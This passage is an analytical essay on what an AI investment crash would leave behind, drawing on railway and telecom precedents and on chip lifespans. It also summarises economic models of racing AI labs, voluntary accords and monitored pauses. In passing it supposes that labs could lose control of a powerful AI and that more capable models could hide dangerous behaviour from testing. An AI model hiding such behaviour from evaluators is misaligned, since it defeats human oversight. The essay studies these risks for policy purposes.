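Thompson applied both theories to AI in November 2025, when he was sure it was a bubble. He expected two kinds of benefit, physical infrastructure and a burst of inventions and skills. His example of an invention was XMLHttpRequest, which Microsoft created in 1999 while competing with Netscape. It let a web page fetch new data without reloading, which made useful software possible in a browser.

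He worried that the AI boom would leave behind less infrastructure than earlier booms, because so much of the money goes into short-lived chips. By March 2026 he no longer thought the spending was a bubble, arguing that AI agents create enough real demand to justify it (TBPN Digest (2026)). If he is right, the spending may not leave behind any cheap infrastructure.

### British railways in the 1840s

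During the Railway Mania, Britain tripled its railway mileage in seven years. The figures in the table come from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), except total revenue, which is calculated from the other two columns.

| Year | Miles in service | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 2,240 | £3,280 | £7.3 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |
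| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

Promoters had told investors that new railway lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a year. The lines cost 50 to 100% more than that, and most brought in only £1,000 to £1,500. An index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko estimates that the spending was equivalent, relative to the size of the economy, to $4–5 trillion in the United States today. Its collapse helped push Britain into a recession, as Krugman notes in comparing the railway mania with AI.

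The country kept the railways, and people used them. Total revenue doubled even as investors lost money. But the lines did not pass cheaply to new owners. Parliament had limited how much railway companies could borrow, so few went bankrupt, and their shareholders earned less than they had hoped.

If recovery means building on the same scale again, it took more than a decade. Britain's next railway mania, in the 1860s, added about as much mileage as the previous one, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024).

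The competing companies also built a wasteful network. Odlyzko puts its inefficiency at 25 to 35% of mileage, but he thinks central planners in the 1840s would probably have done worse, because most experts misunderstood where demand would come from.

### Telecom fibre around 2000

The telecom boom left far more unused capacity. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares supply and demand on American long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies increased the length of fibre about fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold.

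In June 2001, Deseret News reported that 95% of fibre-optic lines were idle. That figure exaggerates the waste. Extra fibre costs little compared with digging a trench, so companies deliberately lay more than they need. But even the capacity companies had equipped for use was mostly empty. Traffic filled only 5 to 15% of the internet's main routes, according to an estimate in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*.

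Lease prices on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70% in two years, Light Reading reported. The price of a ten-year contract for one type of line fell 85%, from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001. The annual price of leasing a line between Los Angeles and New York was $1.8 million in early 2000 and later fell to $200,000.

Estimates of the recovery time range from about five to nine years. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) described demand beginning to use up the idle fibre, while Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* dates full use to 2010. Supply had outgrown demand 125-fold and internet traffic was doubling every year, so by a rough calculation demand would need ln(125)/ln(2), or about seven years, to catch up.

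Even so, companies never used much of the original fibre. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had the impression that better fibre arrived before they did, and that some companies pulled it through empty pipes left over from the boom. He had no reliable data on how often this happened. Using the old fibre also took more money. The telecom company Qwest said that connecting and equipping it cost one to two times as much as laying it (Shread (2001), in *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*).

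Equipment makers suffered most. Spending on telecom equipment grew 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell 24% in 2001, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). Meanwhile, total revenue from telecom services kept rising.

### What would an AI crash leave behind?

Fibre installed in 2000 could carry far more data once companies attached better equipment to its ends. AI chips can't be improved as much after they are installed. Better software has made Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, two to three times as fast, according to research cited by Fortune (2025), but its owner can't upgrade the hardware.

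| Asset | How long it stays useful | Value to AI after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 3–9 years, in dispute | Cheap compute immediately, but less each year |
| Buildings | 15–20 years or more | Space for new chips, if the cooling suits them |
| Grid connections | As long as the site is in use | Saves a wait of 5–7 years in many regions |
| Power plants | Decades | Cheap electricity, especially from solar and nuclear plants |
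| Chip factories | Many years, with upgrades | More chips as soon as orders return |
| Trained staff | As long as they stay in the field | New research and faster rebuilding |

A large share of the money, about 65% at Alphabet, goes into the assets with the shortest lives.

The other assets are valuable because they are slow to replace. A company with an empty building and a working grid connection could restart in months instead of years, because it needs only new chips. Sterling (2026) notes in *Bubble or Boom?* that electricity was already scarce enough in late 2026 that some AI hardware sat in warehouses for lack of power.

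Power plants and chip factories would also be useful outside AI. Thompson thinks new electricity supply could be the boom's greatest benefit, especially if the cost of building it is written off in bankruptcy.

Trained staff are harder to preserve. Engineers who lose their jobs keep their skills, but experienced teams break up and some people leave for other industries. Laid-off engineers may also take up ideas that investors had no patience for during the boom.

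### How long do chips stay useful?

The claim that AI hardware is nearly worthless after three years comes from *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (Brightman, 2026). Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, calculated the yearly profit on an H100 that customers rent 60% of the time. He took the chip's rental income and subtracted running costs, a fifth of the purchase price, and an 8% return on the chip's remaining book value. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports that the chip made $36,000 in its second year but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

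Brightman's argument is more limited than the word "worthless" in Tully's headline suggests. He says the chip stays in service in its fourth year because it still earns more than it costs to run. After a crash, that comparison is what matters, because the purchase price is a sunk cost.

His result also depends on falling rents. He cites a price below $1 an hour in early 2026 on the spot market, where customers rent chips for short periods. At 60% use, a chip is rented for 5,256 hours a year, so an extra 84 cents an hour in rent would have eliminated the fourth-year loss. If he assumed a rent of $1 for that year, the chip would have broken even at about $1.84. One-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, and rents later rose further.

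Rental evidence from 2026 also points to longer chip lives. SemiAnalysis found that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed contracts that run through 2028. The cloud company CoreWeave rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

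The chips don't seem to wear out quickly either. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that the operators of a research cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s had replaced only six chips in total, less than 1% a year for either type. Google kept renting out an older chip, the P100, until nine years after its launch. But Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, partly because an unnamed Google architect said that heavy use destroys them.

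Investors care about chip lifetimes because they affect reported profits. Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing crash, estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation on their equipment by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies disagree about how long servers last. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate while Meta lengthened its own, according to Hashrate Index.

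The 2026 rental evidence comes from a period of shortage. In a glut, old chips would probably lose their customers first, but many owners would still keep them running at very low rents. A crash would also leave spare power and space, and a lack of these is one of the main reasons to scrap old chips.

### How a crash would unfold

A fall in share prices alone might change little. In an exchange on the writer Benjamin Todd's newsletter, one side argues that a crash would end the rapid growth in investment and slow progress in compute and algorithms. The other replies that shares could crash without investment falling much, because the hyperscalers have other income. But that income no longer covers all the spending at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. If lenders and shareholders stopped funding them, they would have to draw on reserves or build less.

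Labs that depend on investors would have to cut costs sooner. They could stop experiments within weeks, but switching off products would lose them revenue. AI progress might look normal for several months, because labs would still release nearly finished models and builders would complete nearly finished data centres. After that, there would be fewer new models and fewer research results to build on.

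The cuts would free up chips. By the earlier rough estimate, five leading labs devoted a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute to developing models, so halving that work would release 10 to 12% of the total. Rental prices for chips would fall, and owners in financial trouble would start selling equipment.

Used chips could be hard to sell. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly the companies that already have too many chips. Cash-rich companies could buy whole data centres at a discount, and so could governments that want compute for universities or public services. Buyers might also be abroad. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain in the long term from an American crash.

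Whether a bubble leaves AI further ahead than it would otherwise have been depends on how long construction stops afterward. Suppose that without a bubble, companies would have doubled the compute stock every year, but instead they triple it every year for three years, buy nothing for two, then return to doubling it. After one year without buying, they still have more compute than they would have had without the bubble (27 times the starting stock rather than 16), but after two years they have less (27 times rather than 32).

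| Year | Compute with steady building | Compute with a boom and crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (crash) | 8 | 27 |
| 4 | 16 | 27 |
| 5 | 32 | 27 |
| 6 | 64 | 54 |

At the time of the crash, there is 3.4 times as much compute as steady building would have produced. Steady building would take ln(3.4)/ln(2) years, or about 21 months, to reach that level. If construction then stops for one year, the world keeps a lasting lead of about nine months in compute over steady building. If it stops for two years, the world ends up about three months behind, and if it stops for three years, about 15 months behind.

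These figures assume that every chip keeps working. In the example, two-thirds of the chips are less than a year old when the crash comes. If chips last three years, a third of them have stopped working two years after the crash, and all of them have after three. If chips last six years, 96% are still working three years after the crash.

The long-lived assets would shorten the halt or speed up growth once it ends. If grid connections and chip factories are ready, companies can add compute quickly as soon as they have money again. The boom may also have produced better algorithms, which would remain after a crash.

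### Could cheap chips make up for lost funding?

Lower chip rents could partly make up for a cut in labs' funding. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research, $7 billion of it on compute and $3 billion on staff. If its funding halves and it keeps all its staff, it has $2 billion left for compute. It could still rent as many chips as before if rents fell by 71%, for example from $2.74 to about $0.78 an hour. Telecom lease prices fell by about that much in two years.

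Labs with fixed contracts might have to wait for lower compute rents. New labs and university researchers would get them immediately, if they could find any funding.

The main objection is that labs and data centre owners depend on the same investors. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Losses on data centres would make these investors less willing to give labs more cash. They might offer spare chips instead, at little cost to themselves, but labs would still need cash to pay researchers.

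The effect on labs would also depend on what caused the crash. If investors pulled back while customers kept paying, labs would lose funding without getting very cheap chips, because data centres would stay fairly full. If customers left, chips would become much cheaper, but labs would lose the revenue they need to rent them. Telecom customers got very cheap capacity even though traffic kept growing, because supply had outgrown demand 125-fold. AI chips were nearly all in use for most of 2026, so a crash soon afterwards would be unlikely to leave a surplus anywhere near that large.

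## Does abundant compute make the race between labs more dangerous?

Abundant compute probably makes the race more dangerous if it speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work. The danger is that competition leads labs to cut corners on safety and one of them causes a disaster, for example by losing control of a powerful AI. Abundant compute could make the race safer if it gave one lab a large enough lead to take more care without being overtaken. Researchers have modelled both possibilities, but nobody has measured the quantities that determine which one applies.

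### Two different races

The race between companies to build capacity by buying chips and constructing data centres is different from the race between labs to develop capability by training better models. A company can do well in one and badly in the other. For example, SpaceX has enough capacity to rent a large part of it to Anthropic and Google, whose models are ahead of its own.

Competition to build computing capacity can intensify the race between labs to develop more capable models. With more chips, labs can train their next models sooner, which leaves less time to study the current ones. Abundant compute may also let more labs stay close behind the leader, so the leader can't slow down without losing its place.

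But labs can also use extra chips for safety research, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. And if one lab gets most of the extra capacity, it may be able to spend months on testing and still finish ahead.

### The first model of an AI race

Formal work on this problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of causing one.

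The teams may also dislike one another. Their enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up:

leader's safety = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

The runner-up can win only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the size of the lead. When the leader chooses the safety level in the formula, the runner-up no longer gains by taking that risk. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1, and 0.6 if enmity is 0.5.

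The table applies the model's formulas to teams whose abilities range from 0 to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The model doesn't include compute, but it suggests that who gets compute matters as much as how much there is. Cheap capacity makes a disaster more likely if it brings in more competitors or helps followers catch up, and less likely if it widens the leader's advantage.

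### When does cheaper compute make labs less careful?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added compute to this kind of race. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B · P^β

safety = A · S^α · performance^(−θ)

P and S are the compute used for performance and safety, and A and B are constants. The exponents β and α set how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, and θ sets how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. Safety is measured as the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one.

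If compute becomes cheaper and a lab buys c times as much for each purpose, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). More compute makes the lab safer if θ is below α/β and less safe if θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical competing labs choose how to split their compute. They found it by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, not by mathematical proof.

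The table shows what happens when a lab with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples its compute for both purposes, with α and β both equal to 0.5.

| θ | Change in the odds of avoiding disaster | New chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 93% |
| 1 | unchanged | 90% |
| 2 | half as high | 82% |

Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI. It might be negative in markets where only safe products sell, such as the market for self-driving cars. It would be high if more capable models were much better at hiding dangerous behaviour.

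If compute becomes cheaper for only one lab, a modest discount can raise the danger, but a very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because the lab's rivals can no longer compete and it can devote its cheap compute to safety. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A lab that also valued having powerful AI sooner might keep rushing even with no close rival.

No lab seems to have that kind of lead in compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, with Google DeepMind in between. Investors who give a favoured lab cheap compute may therefore be making the race closer or more intense without making any lab secure enough to slow down. Jensen and colleagues find that this can happen even when the favoured lab is somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals.

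### How Gan models three racing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed model of how labs would use a growing stock of compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each of the three labs divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

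Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff at a speed of:

dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^0.5

K is the lab's compute and x is the share it uses for capability research. The exponent of 0.5 is the research elasticity, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. φ(F) is the productivity of research at each level of capability, which rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models help with the research.

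The rate at which a catastrophe could occur at any moment is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a model with capability F at all. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the lab's safety knowledge, which grows by about one unit a year if the lab keeps 5% of its compute for safety research. Each year of that research therefore cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been.

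A lab that slows down has more time to learn before it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the benefit of learning usually outweighs the risk from the extra time.

A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances. A lab with a one-year head start over a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival.

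### Why cutting research compute causes only a short delay

If a lab at full speed halves its research compute, its takeoff takes 22.1 months instead of 18. With the baseline numbers, Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff, T, becomes:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

T is in months and x is the percentage of compute used for capability research. Halving x from 50 to 25 multiplies the last term by √2, so the right-hand side rises from 2.83 to 3.59, and T rises to 22.1.

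| Share of compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months |
| 25% | 22.1 months |
| 12.5% | 26.6 months |
| 5% | 33.1 months |
| 0.06% | 69 months |

The delay is short partly because of the research elasticity and because the lab's compute keeps growing. A lab that halves the share of compute it uses for research has as much research compute after six months as it had at the start. If compute did not grow and full speed still took 18 months, halving research compute would stretch the takeoff to about 25.5 months. That delay of about 7.5 months is nearly twice as long as the delay with growing compute. Fast-growing compute therefore makes a partial slowdown less effective.

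### How much does competition speed up the labs?

Gan compares racing labs to labs that follow a common rule. The rule sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximize their combined payoff.

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
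| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can delay AI by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Racing labs go so fast because each one needs a much larger reduction in hazard to justify a delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting their money a month later. A racing lab needs a reduction of about 8.3 points. It bears only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. Going faster also improves its chance of winning the prize, which adds the other 7.5 points.

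The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the difference in the chance of catastrophe if it is removed first, but only 39% if labs are first made to count all the danger they create, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also much more willing to take risks for the prize.

One lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule.

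More safety research helps, but racing labs offset some of the benefit. If every lab has to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the labs use all the rest for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. It falls to 4% if a common rule also limits their speed.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He then chose the value of a head start so that racing labs would use exactly 50% of their compute for research. The model can therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a fast race, but not that real labs face one that strong.

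A common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if that chance is 75% at full speed, but by only 21 points if it is 25%. The contest's average share of that reduction also drops, from 65% to 44%.

The model doesn't fit under some plausible assumptions. If the full-speed takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no value of a head start makes labs settle on a 50% research share, because the danger is so concentrated that getting through it quickly can be better than slowing down. The model also doesn't fit if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because labs would then use more than 50% even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, but those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be riskier.

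The 69 months under the common rule is not a recommendation either, because the labs' payoff in the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff, the benefits of better medicine or science arriving sooner, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

The model's most important limitation for judging abundant compute is that safety research depends on the share of compute a lab gives it, not the amount. The model therefore assumes that doubling a lab's compute speeds up capability research but not safety research. If safety research also benefited from more chips, abundant compute would look less dangerous than it does in this model.

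### Could labs slow down without a rule?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for labs to slow the development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

Their model has two labs, which can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable lab is ahead of safety. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster during that time is a constant rate, λ, however far ahead the lab is.

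Whether the labs race depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, they can't sustain a slowdown, because each gains more from racing than it loses from the risk. Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a lab would do better to slow down at times even if its rival never did. Between the two, the labs may sustain a slowdown or race constantly, depending on what each expects of the other.

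This suggests a way to ask what extra compute would do, although the model itself has no compute in it. Fudenberg and Koh set the labs' top speed at 1. If it is m instead, and safety advances at speed g, the cutoffs become:

lower cutoff = (m − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (m − g)α

Here α is how quickly a lab's own progress raises its profits, and β is how quickly its rival's progress reduces them. In the table, α is 2, β is 1 and the danger is 0.8.

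| | Top speed of labs | Speed of safety | Cutoffs | Result when λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Either outcome |
| Compute speeds up capabilities only | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 and 3 | Racing |
| Compute doubles both speeds | 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | Racing |
| Both speeds rise by the same amount | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Either outcome |

Doubling the speed of both capabilities and safety progress still leads to racing, because a lab can now gain twice as much each year by ignoring safety, while the yearly risk stays the same. A slowdown remains possible only if safety progress speeds up by at least as much, in absolute terms, as capabilities progress. But if the danger grows as a lab's capabilities get further ahead of safety, faster progress also makes racing riskier, which gives labs more reason to hold back.

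Voluntary restraint looks more promising in this model than in Gan's because the labs can react to each other. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it can't promise to slow down only while the others do.

Labs can react to their rivals only if they know what those rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that slowdowns are harder to sustain when labs can hide new models for a while, since a cheating lab can build a larger lead before anyone responds. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their strongest models private. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because teams in their model choose a safety level only once. A team that knows a rival is close takes less care, and has no later chance to reward the rival's restraint.

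### The White House Accord

The leading labs have made a joint promise about safety, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes the text, each company commits to four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
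2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding".

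In Gan's model, an accord like this doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more or better safety research. If audits made safety research more productive, labs would race faster and lose about 26 to 34% of the benefit. The model doesn't cover other things audits might do, such as catching a dangerous AI system before release.

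The accord does nothing to restrain the race for capacity either. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the four largest spenders, are not among the six companies. Trump backed more data centres at the same time (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

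### Why antitrust law makes agreements harder

Labs that wanted to go further and agree to limit how fast they develop AI could face antitrust problems, because the law restricts agreements between competitors. Gan cites a law firm that says even the accord's regular meetings may raise concerns.

The suspicion is reasonable because companies can all earn more by holding back together, as in the earlier example of four firms competing to buy compute. They would therefore like to limit their spending whether or not it made anyone safer, and their customers would have less computing capacity. Fudenberg and Koh note a similar criticism, that government limits on AI development might mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

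American law leaves some room for cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan argues that the law should distinguish safety standards and limits on research from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

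That distinction makes a limit on capability research easier to defend than a limit on building data centres. Building fewer data centres leaves less capacity for customers, while cutting capability research lets labs use the same chips to serve them. Under Gan's common rule with a maximum delay of one year, the share of compute for customers rises from 45% to about 87%. However, customers would wait longer for better AI models, and Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether they would be better off.

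The government could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because the labs would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another. But turning the accord's four layers into law would still let each lab develop AI as fast as it liked.

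## Does a large stock of compute make a pause harder to agree and keep?

A large stock of compute probably makes a pause in frontier AI harder to agree and keep, mainly because the stock keeps growing. New chips arriving during a pause would let a country that cheats catch up faster, and let everyone move faster once the pause ends. The spending also means investors and suppliers have a lot to lose from a pause. But most of the chips sit in very large data centres, where inspectors can find and count them more easily than if they were scattered.

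### What builds up during a pause

Compute overhang is compute that accumulates while development is restrained and that labs could use as soon as the restraint ends. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Two more years of that growth would make the stock about 11 times as large (3.3²). A lab with the same share of it could then repeat a 100-day training run in about nine days, or do a run 11 times as large in 100 days.

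An overhang would undo part of a pause's delay by making later progress faster. AI still wouldn't arrive sooner than without a pause, because labs would have had those chips anyway. In Gan's takeoff model from the previous section, compute doubles every six months and the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. If every lab stopped at the start for two years and then resumed at full speed, the takeoff would take 6.5 months from that point, so the pause would delay its end by 12.5 months.

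The size of the overhang depends on what the pause stops. The table shows how much more a lab could do with a training run after two years. It assumes that where research continues, algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate.

| What the pause stops | Chips | Algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest training runs | 11 times | 12 times | about 130 times |
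| All capability research | 11 times | no change | 11 times |
| All capability research, with chip growth slowing to 1.5 times a year | 2.3 times | no change | 2.3 times |
| All capability research and all growth in the stock | no change | no change | no change |

The first row probably overstates the overhang, because a ban on the largest runs would also stop the large experiments that show which ideas work at scale.

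### Would the chips really pile up?

A pause would reduce demand for chips, which is one reply to the overhang argument, but the direct effect would be modest. By the earlier rough estimate, the five leading labs used between a fifth and a quarter of the world's AI chips to develop models at the end of 2025. If that demand disappeared and the rest grew as before, the stock would still be about eight times as large after two years.

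The indirect effect could be much bigger, because companies are building partly for models that don't exist yet. If they expected no better models for years, they would have less reason to order chips. But they have already committed to over $3 trillion of future spending, so many chips would arrive anyway. A pause on only the largest training runs would reduce demand less than a broader pause would, since labs would keep improving their products.

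AI Impacts, a research group, looked for overhangs in other technologies and found no clear examples, but this is weak evidence that a pause in AI would not create one. A comment on the group's survey points out that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. Games, databases and existing AI products would still give chipmakers reasons to improve their chips.

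A pause could also stop research on algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines limits on training runs with restrictions on dangerous research, while leaving current AI applications available. The research restrictions would keep better algorithms from adding to the overhang, but the chips would remain. They would also be hard to enforce. Barnett's catalogue suggests that about half of past algorithmic innovations needed no more than eight H100s, too few for an inspector to notice.

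### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

Growing compute could end a pause early, even if nobody minded the burst of progress afterwards. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

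If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is:

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

When both countries pause, the gap in capability between them stays the same. But the country that is behind keeps adding to its stock of chips, so the later it starts a secret programme, the faster its research will be and the less time it will take to catch up.

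The catch-up time is also how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart before it loses its lead. Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If it is caught in time, both countries race and it gets 1.0.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to reach that 32%, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because a pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race.

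| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost for each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the countries would no longer agree to continue. If monitoring costs half as much, they can continue until month 31.8. By then, too little of a three-year pause is left for the follower to catch up.

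A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. Governments that wanted more certainty would need more monitoring and would reach their limit sooner.

### What the dates depend on

The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute grows and the follower can do its own research, the follower needs less and less time to close a fixed lead. The dates come from numbers that Gan chose for illustration, and he notes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI. The table shows how long the countries can sustain the pause when one assumption changes.

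| Change to the example | Pause holds until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat faster as compute grows | month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | it never starts |
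| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | month 25.5 |

The model makes an agreement easier by assuming that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that both countries learn of every finding. It makes one harder by treating being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat. With Gan's numbers, a leader that was overtaken would still reach the end of the takeoff first after restarting on schedule, so a follower that cared only about finishing first would gain little from cheating.

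A greater risk of catastrophe can also make a pause harder to keep. In the example, a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 80%, as in Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research gradually makes that threat believable again, and the countries can sustain the agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

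Gan also assumes that compute grows at the same rate with or without a pause. If a pause reduced demand for chips, the time to respond would shrink more slowly. If the follower's compute stopped growing, the time to respond wouldn't shrink at all.

In the simulation, a pause that holds has large benefits despite the overhang. If the first country to finish the takeoff can also make the other's AI safe, a two-year mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. Otherwise, the pause cuts it only from 99% to 79%.

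### How Plan A would handle growing compute

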